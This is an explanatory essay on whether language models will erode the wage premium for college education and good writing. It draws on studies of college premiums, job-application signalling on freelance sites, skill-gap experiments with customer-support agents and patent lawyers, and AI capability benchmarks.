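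The second change corresponds to a higher σ, the elasticity of substitution. Raising σ from 2 to 2.5 in the earlier invented economy lowers the premium from 82% to 61%, with still one graduate for every two other workers and a relative demand of 0.5.

Job advertisements fit this account. In 2010, employers asked for a degree in 1.2 online advertisements for every one in which they didn't, and by 2020 the ratio had fallen to 0.6. Some of that drop may have occurred because employers of less-educated workers moved their recruitment online.

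Bengali told McKay that the pattern started long before AI and that she wouldn't attribute it to AI specifically. The payoff to college has been shrinking because a four-year degree cost about 40% more in 2022–23 than in 2000–01, while the premium stayed roughly the same.

### Why graduates might gain only while technology is new

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, propose that graduates' wage advantage fades as technologies age. This could explain both the rise in the premium and its flattening. The burst of invention in the 1980s and 1990s made the mix of technologies in use younger, and the mix then aged as invention slowed.

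The 2025 version, *New Technologies and the College Premium*, gives an equation for how the demand for graduates changes as a technology gets older:

graduate jobs ÷ other jobs = e^(1.19 − 0.011 × age) × (graduate wage ÷ other wage)^(−1.4)

Age is the number of years since the technology emerged. The last term reflects employers hiring fewer graduates when graduates are more expensive. If graduates earn 90% more than other workers, a brand-new technology has about 134 graduate jobs for every 100 non-graduate jobs, so graduates hold 57% of the jobs. After 80 years, the ratio is about 55 to 100, and graduates hold 36%. If the wage gap stays constant, the ratio takes about 63 years to halve.

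A permanently faster pace of invention raises the premium only temporarily. Suppose inventors produce 30 important technologies a year for a century, and 60 a year after that. At first, an unusually large share of the technologies in use is new, so graduates are in demand. Decades later, the older technologies also date from the faster period, so the mix of ages and the premium return to their earlier levels. But the premium would be permanently lower if other workers could learn each technology faster from then on. Language models might make this possible by teaching anyone to use an unfamiliar tool, although Hassan and colleagues don't estimate this effect.

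To date each technology, the researchers looked for two-word phrases that appeared in at least 100 patents but were not common in English before 1930, then matched them to Wikipedia articles. The matching sometimes goes wrong. Their 2025 list of each year's leading new technology has USB storage devices in 1950, decades before USB existed, probably because an older phrase led to the wrong article. Several other ways of counting also show a surge in the 1980s and 1990s, so such errors may not change the overall trend much.

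Another possible problem is that all the job advertisements in the study date from 2010 to 2023. Hydraulic fluid might involve fewer graduates than mobile software because it's a different kind of technology, rather than because it's older. But when Hassan and colleagues followed the same technologies over those years, demand for graduates fell even faster. They also infer each job's need for a degree from its occupation. For example, they count every paralegal advertisement as 45% graduate, so they would miss an employer who stopped requiring paralegals to have degrees.

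The theory also explains some patterns that a general rise in demand for graduates doesn't. New technologies reach dense cities first, and the premium rose most there. In New York, graduates came to earn nearly 2.5 times as much as other workers, compared with about twice as much nationally. NBER reports that the premium grew 8.7 log points more in urban than in rural areas between 1980 and 2005, and that the model produces 6.2 of those points. The model also predicts that the premium would rise first among young workers, as it did.

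The theory explains only part of the increase in demand, though. The 2025 version estimates that demand for graduates has grown by 105 log points since 1980 and attributes about a quarter of that to the pace of invention. The rest is assigned to other changes in production, whose size is set to make the model fit the data.

The same version forecasts that the premium will be halfway back to its long-run level by 2080, unless the pace of invention changes again. The long-run level is 40 log points, or about 49%, and the burst of invention added about 25 log points. Halfway back, graduates would earn roughly 70% more than other workers. On this account, part of today's premium would fade with or without AI, but most of it would remain in 2080.

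### Technology and occupations since 1850

In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) compared the text of American patents since 1850 with a language model's descriptions of each occupation's tasks in every decade. They count a task as exposed when it closely resembles the patents of its time, so exposure can come from any new technology. For instance, patents for automatic telephone exchanges match the work of telephone operators, and a patent for a calculating machine matches accountants' work on financial statements.

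Employment in occupations whose tasks were one standard deviation more exposed on average grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over the next decade. But for a given average, employment grew by 6 or 7 points more when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Software that files an economist's expenses, for example, leaves more time for economics, whereas an automatic telephone exchange could do nearly everything an operator did. Average exposure and its concentration explain only about 2% of the variation in growth between occupations, so they are of little use for predicting what will happen to any particular job.

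Between 1910 and 2020, employment in the fifth of jobs with the most educated workers grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the fifth with the least educated. Liu and colleagues attribute 1.1 of those points to technology. Jobs with more educated workers grew fastest between 1910 and 1960, when technology explains the smallest part of the difference. That fits Katz's view that the expansion of schooling drove much of the change.

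The kind of work that technology replaced also changed. New technology consistently reduced employment in jobs whose manual tasks it could do. Jobs whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology tended to grow until the 1960s, perhaps because tools such as calculating machines made office workers more useful. After that they tended to shrink, as computers and software began to do the work. "This is a 50-year trend in the making," Seegmiller said in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026).

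Liu and colleagues expect AI to continue the trend and partly reverse the twentieth century's shift towards educated work. Their model predicts that over the next five to ten years demand will move towards jobs that pay less and require less education. According to Kellogg Insight, jobs that require average education would lose the most. These could include many clerical jobs, which gained much from the growth of offices.

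This forecast depends heavily on Liu and colleagues' assumption that AI will take over cognitive tasks that don't need much experience, as machines took over manual tasks. Given that assumption, it's not surprising that educated workers lose ground. The historical evidence supports the idea that replacing most of a job's tasks reduces employment in it, but it doesn't show which tasks AI will replace. The study also measures employment rather than pay, and lower demand for educated workers would reduce their wage premium only if their numbers didn't fall to match.

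Jobs built on dealing with people have been the safest so far. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between the exposure of these tasks and employment. But inventors had barely tried to automate interpersonal tasks, which accounted for only about 5% of task-related patents by 2010, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*. The evidence comes from a century when hardly any machine could hold a conversation, so it is a poor guide to what happens once machines can.

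### Whether the premium dates from 1800, 1880 or 1980

For most workers, 1800 is too early a starting date for the wage premium. English industry was using more unskilled labour, and the pay advantage of craftsmen over labourers didn't rise. The best evidence for an early start is Katz's series for American clerks, whose relative pay was already growing after 1825. But clerks were a tiny group then, and what raised their pay may not have raised the pay of other literate workers, such as carpenters.

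A date around 1880 fits better, although no single year marks the change. By the end of the nineteenth century, large organisations were hiring many people mainly to handle text and figures, and paying them considerably more than production workers. The patent data are least informative for this period. Liu and colleagues find no clear relationship between exposure and employment from 1880 to 1920, possibly because the census changed how it classified jobs or because the technology of the time helped workers more than it replaced them.

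The college wage premium was near a low point in 1980, down from about 47% in 1961, so any graph that starts there shows a dramatic rise and makes the premium look newer than it is. Katz's series shows a substantial premium in 1914, though today's is higher. The boom that began in 1980 was in the pay of college graduates in particular.

The choice of date depends partly on which level of education one means. Being able to sign one's name brought a modest advantage in the nineteenth century, and almost none where nearly everyone could do it. Around 1900 the scarce qualification was high school, and by 1980 it was a college degree. Each time schools made one level of education common, the extra pay moved to a higher one. The claim that the premium is a historical exception is about right in that a broad market for educated workers is recent. But it is wrong to treat the premium since then as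 a single, continuous one that AI might now end, because Americans with a high-school education had already lost most of their premium by 1960.

These dates are all for the United States, and the office economy may have developed on a different schedule elsewhere. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the US college wage premium had already been flat for at least seven years by Katz's measure, and for more than twenty by Bengali and colleagues'. So a small fall after that date isn't, by itself, evidence that language models caused it.

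## Whether employers paid for good writing or for what it revealed about the writer

A firm that hires a programmer may have little use for elegant prose, but it might still take a carefully written letter as a sign that the applicant will write careful code. The part of the writing premium that employers pay for such signals is at risk once a language model can write the letter. Before 1800, a well-written letter often showed mainly that the writer came from a prosperous family, whereas a modern employer hopes to learn from it how well the applicant will work.

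### How a costly application reveals ability

The economist Michael Spence proposed the standard model of signalling in 1973. He applied it to education, but it works equally well for job applications.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the applicants for a freelance job would do work worth $200 and the other half would do work worth $100. Employers can't tell the two groups apart, but they can see whose applications address the details of the job. Writing such an application takes an able worker $30 worth of time, while a less able worker needs $120 worth because they struggle to understand what the job involves.

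Employers offer $200 to anyone who sends a detailed application and $100 to everyone else. Able workers write a detailed application because it raises their pay by $100 and takes only $30 worth of effort. Less able workers don't, because the same application would take them $120 worth of effort. Employers are right about both groups, so they have no reason to change their offers. A detailed application therefore earns a $100 premium even though it has no use after the hiring decision.

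Now suppose a language model lets anyone write a detailed application for $1. Everybody sends one, so employers can't use it to identify able workers and can offer no more than the average value of the work, $150. The premium falls from $100 to zero. After the cost of writing, able workers' income drops from $170 to $149 and less able workers' income rises from $100 to $149, even though both groups do the job as well as before.

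The signal fails well before writing is free, because less able workers start sending detailed applications once doing so costs them less than $100. But the signal would still work if the language model mostly helped able workers. If their cost fell to $5 and other workers' cost fell only to $110, a detailed application would identify able workers more cheaply than before.

In this example the same work gets done, and people waste less time on applications. The loss is more serious when employers hire only a few applicants and can no longer pick out the good ones.

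### What employers paid for on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a short written proposal. Employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so they badly need a way to sort them.

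The data cover 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. In April 2023 the website gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal for them. The researchers could see who used it, but employers couldn't.

To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about it, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general qualities, including clear English and a professional tone. The points were combined as follows:

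score = (18 ÷ 28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

The score runs from 0 to 18. A proposal got no tailoring points if it was nearly identical to another one from the same worker. In a small check, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other. The average score was 5.2 before ChatGPT appeared. By 2024, proposals from the website's AI tool averaged 11.9.

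Next they estimated how the score affected a worker's chance of being hired, compared with price, reputation and a few other characteristics. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher helped as much as a price cut of $26, when the average winning bid was $113. From late March 2024 it helped only as much as a cut of $15, so employers still valued the signal, but much less. The value of a single point fell by a larger proportion, from about $9.20 to $3.30, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points.

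Before ChatGPT, employers hiring for these coding jobs paid more for applications that scored higher on tailoring, which was evidence that the applicant had thought about the job. They paid no detectable premium for clear, professional English.

Galdin and Silbert argue that employers valued tailored proposals because they revealed effort. Before ChatGPT, the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer on it. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer on the proposal were also more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Accounting for this time shrinks the link between a proposal's tailoring score and five-star work by about 41%. In the 2024 data, the score no longer predicted five-star work, and among people who used the AI tool, those who spent longer had lower scores. Workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the post and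 writing the proposal, so a chatbot didn't have to write very well to replace that effort.

### Who gets hired when the signal disappears

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each worker in it has some level of ability and a minimum price at which the job is worth taking, and chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort has this cost:

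cost = effort² ÷ (2 × e^ability)

Doubling the effort quadruples the burden on the worker, and the same effort is less of a burden for an abler worker, as in Spence's model. More effort raises the score on average, but luck also affects it. Employers see the score but not the effort, and they use the score to estimate ability.

The model, fitted to data from before ChatGPT, implies that employers would pay $52 more for a worker one standard deviation higher in ability. Reputation and the other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the differences in ability, while the proposal score has a correlation of 0.55 with ability. Without proposals, employers would therefore know little about workers' ability.

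Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without proposals, so that workers competed only on price and visible characteristics. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. Able workers tend to have higher minimum prices, probably because they have better alternatives, so they struggle to win on price alone. Hires fell most, by 24%, among workers who were both very able and very expensive. Employers were about as well off as before because they paid less for less able workers.

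The simulation rests on several strong assumptions. Nobody tested the workers, so the model estimates their ability from the effort they chose. If someone spends longer on a proposal than the better chance of getting the job seems to justify, the model treats this as a sign that effort comes easily to that person, and counts it as ability. It would also count extra effort that came from a free afternoon or a strong interest in the job. The five-star ratings give these estimates some support, but they exist only for people who got hired.

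The model also leaves out that some workers accept low pay to build a reputation, so it estimates that more than a quarter of workers would pay to be hired. The simulation treats proposals as worthless, although real employers were still paying $15 for a better one. It also gives employers no new ways to check applicants and assumes that language models don't change how well anyone does the job. So the 19% and 14% are probably closer to an upper limit for this website than to a forecast.

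### What happened to real hiring

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's AI tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how much the important words in a cover letter overlapped with those in the job post. After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, so applicants who wrote their own letters also benefited less from tailoring them. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than newcomers.

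But the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that workers completed and the pay they received didn't change. This conflicts with the 5% fall in the simulation. One explanation is that real employers compensated by giving workers' reputation 22% more weight when deciding whom to contact. The study also covers only the first five months after the tool's launch and doesn't estimate workers' ability, so employers might have made somewhat worse choices without leaving more jobs unfinished. Still, the evidence that losing this signal lowers wages comes from a simulation rather than from observed pay.

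Earlier research suggests that employers also valued clear writing for its own sake. In a 2021 experiment, before ChatGPT, new jobseekers on an online labour market were 8% more likely to be hired if they got software that corrected the writing in their CVs (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023, *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*). If employers had been using good writing only as a sign of ability, the software should have led them to hire people who disappointed them. But employers were no less satisfied, so better writing probably just made it easier to see what a worker could do. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton nevertheless predict that such software will "ruin" writing as a signal.

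That is hard to reconcile with the finding that clear English earned nothing in the coding jobs. The CVs themselves may explain some of the difference. They were only about 70 words long, and most jobseekers were not native English speakers, so correcting mistakes could greatly affect whether an employer understood them.

Applicants for permanent jobs don't seem to have gained as much. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters to one of four large companies in spring 2024. Some students could use ChatGPT, and recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing which students had access. Access raised grades by 0.22 standard deviations, and more for weaker applicants, but had no clear effect on the chance of an interview. It mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, whereas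 recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. Letters from students with access had 39% fewer grammar and spelling mistakes but used longer words, which made them harder to read. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on interviews, and the free version of ChatGPT at the time was much weaker than today's models.

Whether AI makes applicants harder to judge depends on whom it helps. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches, in a field they knew and in one they didn't. They wrote each one alone and then with ChatGPT available. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged whether the writer was an expert. Access to ChatGPT raised the judges' errors by 4–9%, because it made experts and non-experts sound more alike.

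Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, though, access to ChatGPT made the judgements more accurate. Experts in this group gained more than non-experts, perhaps because they knew their field's terms and could tell whether the output made sense. This is the case where a signal survives because more able people benefit most. It may have become rarer since 2023, because a non-expert now needs to know much less to get a convincing letter from a model.

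### What employers use instead

Among replacements for the cover letter, work history has the clearest evidence behind it. It is harder to fake than a letter, but it favors people who already have experience. A graduate applying for a first job has few reviews or past clients, and could once partly make up for that with a good letter.

Employers may also pay for more expensive checks. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, demand for evidence such as a background check or market research rose by 6–9% when the writer had used ChatGPT. The experiments don't show how many firms have changed their hiring.

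Newer data from Upwork, another freelance website, however, suggest that good credentials may now count for less. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 and measured how well different kinds of information predicted who got work. After ChatGPT's release, workers' self-descriptions, education, past jobs and reputation on the site together became about 7.8% less important as predictors in the work most exposed to AI, compared with unexposed work. Price became about 1.1% more important, and demand shifted towards cheaper workers.

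This result and the finding that employers turned to reputation could both be true, despite the apparent conflict, because the Upwork figure combines reputation with credentials and self-description and covers a much longer period. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes different workers' output more alike, so clients care less about who does the job. If so, a better test of ability wouldn't restore the premium, because ability would be worth less to the client. However, the study uses profiles and hourly rates from March 2026 to explain hiring decisions going back to 2021, so clients may have seen different information when they hired.

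Unlike writing samples produced at home, interviews and supervised tests avoid the problem of AI-written applications, at least while someone can check that the applicant is working alone. But interviews are expensive, and Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* notes that firms sometimes have 250 or more candidates for one position. AI might make interviews cheaper. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes a study in which 70,000 applicants spoke to either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The same article reports that AI has made job advertisements more generic too, and that the harm to jobseekers was six times the benefit to employers from the time saved.

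None of these studies tracks how often ordinary employers now use tests, work samples or references, so the evidence of change is much stronger for freelance websites than for law firms or banks. The effects probably differ too, because a freelance job may last a few hours and the employer may never hire again, while a law firm sees an associate's real work within months and can base later pay on it. Losing the signal is therefore more likely to change who gets a first job than what an experienced lawyer earns.

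If firms respond by relying more on degrees, the college wage premium could rise while the premium for writing well falls. The Upwork results show no sign of this, but freelance clients probably care less about degrees than large employers do.

### Whether elites will find new ways to sound different

In *The Quiet Luxury of Language*, Poleg (2023) expects educated elites to adopt coded and complex ways of speaking that are harder to imitate, now that anyone can sound intelligent in writing. He argues that the very rich made a similar change when manufacturers learned to copy expensive clothes cheaply. They switched to plain-looking garments that only other rich people recognise, such as a cashmere baseball cap that costs over $600.

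Poleg also compares AI with printing. Printers made money by selling many copies of the same text, so it was profitable to use the most common dialect, which helped standardise languages across Europe. AI can cheaply produce a different text for every reader. He therefore expects English to spread further but also to split into narrower styles that outsiders can't follow.

This argument relies on analogy, and its examples of elite speech are lines from the television series *Succession*. They illustrate what such a code might sound like but don't show that anyone has changed how they speak because of AI. The mechanism is plausible because it is Spence's signaling model with insiders and outsiders in place of able and less able workers. It works only if the code stays much harder for outsiders to learn than for insiders.

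Language models make it difficult to keep a verbal code exclusive in writing, because they can learn a style from examples and explain its references to anyone who asks. Poleg wrote in 2023 that a *New York Times* editor could easily spot ChatGPT's prose, though he expected this to get harder. In a study by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, recruiters did no better than chance at telling AI-assisted letters from others. A verbal code would probably last longer in live conversation, where people have less opportunity to consult a model.

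Employers might also start to judge writers by whether they used AI. In a second experiment with 401 recruiters, Abbas Nejad and colleagues told some of them which letters had involved AI. These recruiters gave higher ratings to the best letters written without it, and were more likely to invite their writers to the next stage. They didn't treat weak or average letters differently. If this preference lasts, a few excellent writers who can prove they work without AI could keep a premium, but merely competent writers would gain nothing from the same proof.

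## How far language models narrow the gap between strong and weak workers

Able writers whose cover letters no longer stand out can still earn more by doing better work, unless language models also narrow the gap in the quality of that work. People who expect the premium to fall think models will narrow it, because they supply what weaker workers lack. Others expect the premium to last because they think skilled workers will get more out of a model, since they know what to ask for and can tell when the answer is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving some workers a model and comparing how much strong and weak workers improve.

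### The first experiments

In early 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 college-educated professionals to write two short documents typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second document. That half finished 40% faster, and independent reviewers rated their work 18% higher, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026).

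Strong writers also lost part of their lead. The correlation between people's grades on the first and second documents was 0.49 without ChatGPT and 0.25 with it. About two-thirds of the people with access told Noy and Zhang that they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, so the reviewers were often comparing one ChatGPT answer with another. The tasks also took half an hour or less and didn't require knowledge of a particular client or company. Experienced writers might have done better on tasks that required such knowledge.

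Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied real work over a longer period, following 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, and suggested what to ask customers and how to explain the answer. Agents who had it resolved 15% more problems an hour. For novices and less skilled agents, the gain was 34% according to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* and around 30% according to Leigh's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026), which cites the published version of the study. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience without it.

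The best agents gained little. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that their performance even declined slightly, and that nobody knows whether they relied too much on the suggestions or failed to adapt them.

Walsh reports in an article for MIT Sloan that newer and more junior software developers gained most from an AI coding tool. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the least skilled students gained most.

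Part of this narrowing may come from how researchers measure performance. A strong writer whose work already gets nearly full marks has little room to score higher. The notes *Generative AI at work* compare five early experiments, of which only the customer support study measured workers over months.

Grades can also miss what a strong worker adds. In an experiment at Bocconi University in Milan, 1,053 first-year students spent 45 minutes on a business case. ChatGPT raised their average score from 2.09 to about 2.95 on a five-point scale, according to *Human Advancement* (2026), from the newsletter The Signal. Training in causal reasoning made students' ideas more varied but slightly lowered their scores. The graders evidently rewarded polished, standard answers, the kind a language model supplies most easily. An employer who pays for unusual ideas might see a wider gap between these students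 than the graders did.

### Later trials, and cases where skilled workers gained more

In some later trials, weaker workers again gained more than stronger ones. Leigh describes a randomised experiment in which access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. This experiment is more relevant to the college wage premium than most, because it compares people by education rather than by skill within one job. But employers also pay graduates for work that no short experiment includes, such as managing a project for a year.

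The clearest exception is a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues, which the review *AI and jobs* describes. They randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents who worked either with or without an AI chatbot. The chatbot handled routine work and filtered out customers who weren't interested, leaving the agents with the harder conversations. Skilled agents benefited much more than unskilled ones, who took longer on the remaining cases.

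In customer support, by contrast, the AI helped with every part of the conversation, including the difficult parts. The review concludes that dividing the work between person and machine benefits experts, while assistance during the work benefits novices. This fits Autor and Thompson's model, in which automating the easier tasks raises the value of expertise. But the experiment covered only 40 agents and one kind of sales call, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

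If the rule holds, newer AI systems could reverse the early results. Most early trials gave people a chatbot that helped them write or answer questions. AI agents now complete whole tasks, and a person decides what to assign and whether to accept the result. UX Tigers, a website about user experience, predicts that agents will widen skill gaps again because people will differ in how well they decide what to build and pick the best output. This prediction is an opinion, but it follows the logic of the telemarketing experiment.

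Lawyers may have some of the skills needed to use AI well. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Daniel Schwarcz, includes the argument that the questioning skills lawyers learn for depositions and court are ideal for getting good work from AI. Such skills would also give good readers and analysts an advantage over people who accept AI's first answer.

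EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) reports that where economists' work was more exposed to AI, the productivity gap between those with more and less research support was narrower, but the gap between senior and junior economists was wider. One explanation is that AI can do some of a research assistant's work but can't replace a senior economist's sense of which questions matter. The study found only weak evidence that AI raised the average number of working papers. The economists also chose for themselves how to work, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

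### What patent lawyers kept when they lost the assistant

A worker who produces better drafts with AI may or may not be getting better at drafting. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. They gave 90 randomly chosen lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months, while the other 43 worked without it.

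Patent applications are a demanding test because small choices of wording have legal consequences. A lawyer who calls a component "essential", for example, may unintentionally narrow the client's protection. A reviewer therefore has to check more than whether the draft reads well.

The lawyers drafted part of a patent application from an inventor's notes after about 10 days and again after about 90. Attorneys at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts by lawyers with the AI assistant scored 0.34 standard deviations higher the first time and 0.38 higher the second (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, gained more than senior ones.

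Then everyone received a draft full of errors and had to correct it without AI. The Signal reports that the lawyers who had used AI for three months did 0.32 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, so on average using the assistant didn't erode their skill. But the advantage was concentrated among the senior lawyers, who did 0.45 standard deviations better, roughly enough to move a lawyer from the middle of the group to the 67th percentile. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them had strong scores and more had weak ones.

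Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers quoted in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He thinks only lawyers who already had a sound understanding of the work could use it to improve their own skills.

The result for juniors rests on very few people, however. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, reports that only 24 juniors took the unaided test, 7 of whom had worked without AI. If scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the comparison due to chance is

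√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45

standard deviations, which is as large as the seniors' whole gain. The experiment therefore can't rule out that juniors learned as much as seniors did, or that they lost some skill.

The final test may also have suited seniors better, because correcting other people's drafts is closer to their usual work. The researchers had used AI to produce the faulty draft, so lawyers who had spent three months checking an AI assistant's work may have become good at spotting AI mistakes without becoming better at judging drafts written by people.

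Google ran and paid for the experiment and employs Autor's six co-authors. The participating firms also draft patents for Google. The blind grading and the researchers' preregistered plan limit how much these ties could have influenced the scores. About a third of the lawyers in each group dropped out before the last test. Because the rates were similar, dropouts are less likely to explain the difference between the groups.

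Other evidence suggests that what people retain depends on how they use the tool. The Slow Panic's *The apprenticeship cliff* describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4. Both versions improved the students' work during practice. After the researchers took the tools away, students who had used a general assistant that readily gave answers scored 17% below students who had never had AI. Students whose version guided them instead of giving answers showed no such deficit.

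In the customer support study, agents kept some of their gains even when outages made the assistant unavailable. A support agent who sees a good explanation twenty times may remember it. Patent drafting has fewer reusable answers, so juniors in such work may need to do more of the thinking themselves. If so, AI could permanently close the gap in routine writing but leave a gap in judgment that grows as careers progress.

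### Which skills professional writers keep up

Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, asked 403 American writing professionals how much effort they put into 21 skills compared with before they used generative AI. They answered on a seven-point scale:

| Kind of skill | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | 4.69 |
| Tacit | 4.68 |
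| Writing and creative | 4.65 |
| Social | 4.31 |

If 4 means no change, these writers say they are putting slightly more effort, on average, into every kind of skill. But they differ widely, as their explanations of their answers show.

Many of the writers had stopped practising proofreading, correcting text and summarising, and left these to AI. They tended to put more effort into storytelling, persuasive writing, critical thinking and dealing with clients. Some were learning to check AI output for errors, or to edit it to hide that a machine had written it. One copywriter said an agency required AI for its formulaic pieces, so the work now took less effort and left less room for creative input than five years earlier. Others said clients had come to value fast, casual content over researched and reliable content. Such clients might not pay more for a better writer even if they could recognise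 one.

Writers who saw AI as a rival reported working harder on their skills. A one-point increase in rivalry, also on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.23 points more effort overall. Writers who saw AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction, but no extra effort on their writing skills. Many writers saw AI as both, and they reported the most effort on skills in general.

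People can misjudge their own skills, and effort isn't the same as ability. The researchers also deliberately recruited people with positive and negative views of AI, so the survey is better evidence of how writers divide up their work than of how common each attitude is.

Some respondents had stopped working on skills they had never fully developed, because AI could fill the gap. Some had stopped learning new skills altogether. Junior lawyers' scores might have spread out partly because some used the assistant to learn and others used it to avoid learning. OpenAI's usage data, which The Signal also reports, suggest that this matters most for people early in their careers. Six months after their companies adopted OpenAI's tools, early-career workers were sending 13 more messages a week than executives.

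### What models can do without a person

The gap between strong and weak users matters less if a model can do the whole job. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the projects involve design, animation or software, so the index measures freelance work in general more than writing.

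Models already answer clearly stated legal questions well. Sixteen professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions, then compared answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from AI. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said at a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests too (Law360, *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*).

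Work inside an organisation still looks harder for language models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness when a model checks itself.

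The same model matches the hired professional on about two in five freelance projects but falls short of Epoch's staff every time. This may be partly because the tasks differ, and possibly also because Epoch sets a higher standard than the typical freelance client. If the higher standard is the reason, models would compete with ordinary professionals well before they compete with the best ones, and the premium for being very good could last longer than the premium for being competent.

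*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment directly by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would average 50% and would reach 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 26. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near 50% and a third scored below it. Models had meanwhile become much better at most other tasks, so this kind of judgment doesn't seem to improve automatically as they become more capable.

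The test covers one young field in which experts often disagree, and its results may reveal little about whether a model can judge a marketing plan or a legal argument. Still, they give some support to the view that choosing what to work on will stay valuable longer than writing it up. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, so a weakness that researchers measure in models in 2026 may disappear too soon for workers to base a career on it.

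### Why a narrower performance gap need not narrow pay

Many employers don't pay people according to how much they produce. Suppose a strong support agent solves three problems an hour, a weak one solves two, and both earn $20 an hour. If an assistant makes the weak agent 34% faster and doesn't affect the strong one, the strong agent's lead shrinks from 50% to 12%. Their pay is still equal, and the employer gets more work for the same money. Leigh argues that the owners of capital, including the few companies that own the leading models, could take most of the gains from AI even if workers become more equal.

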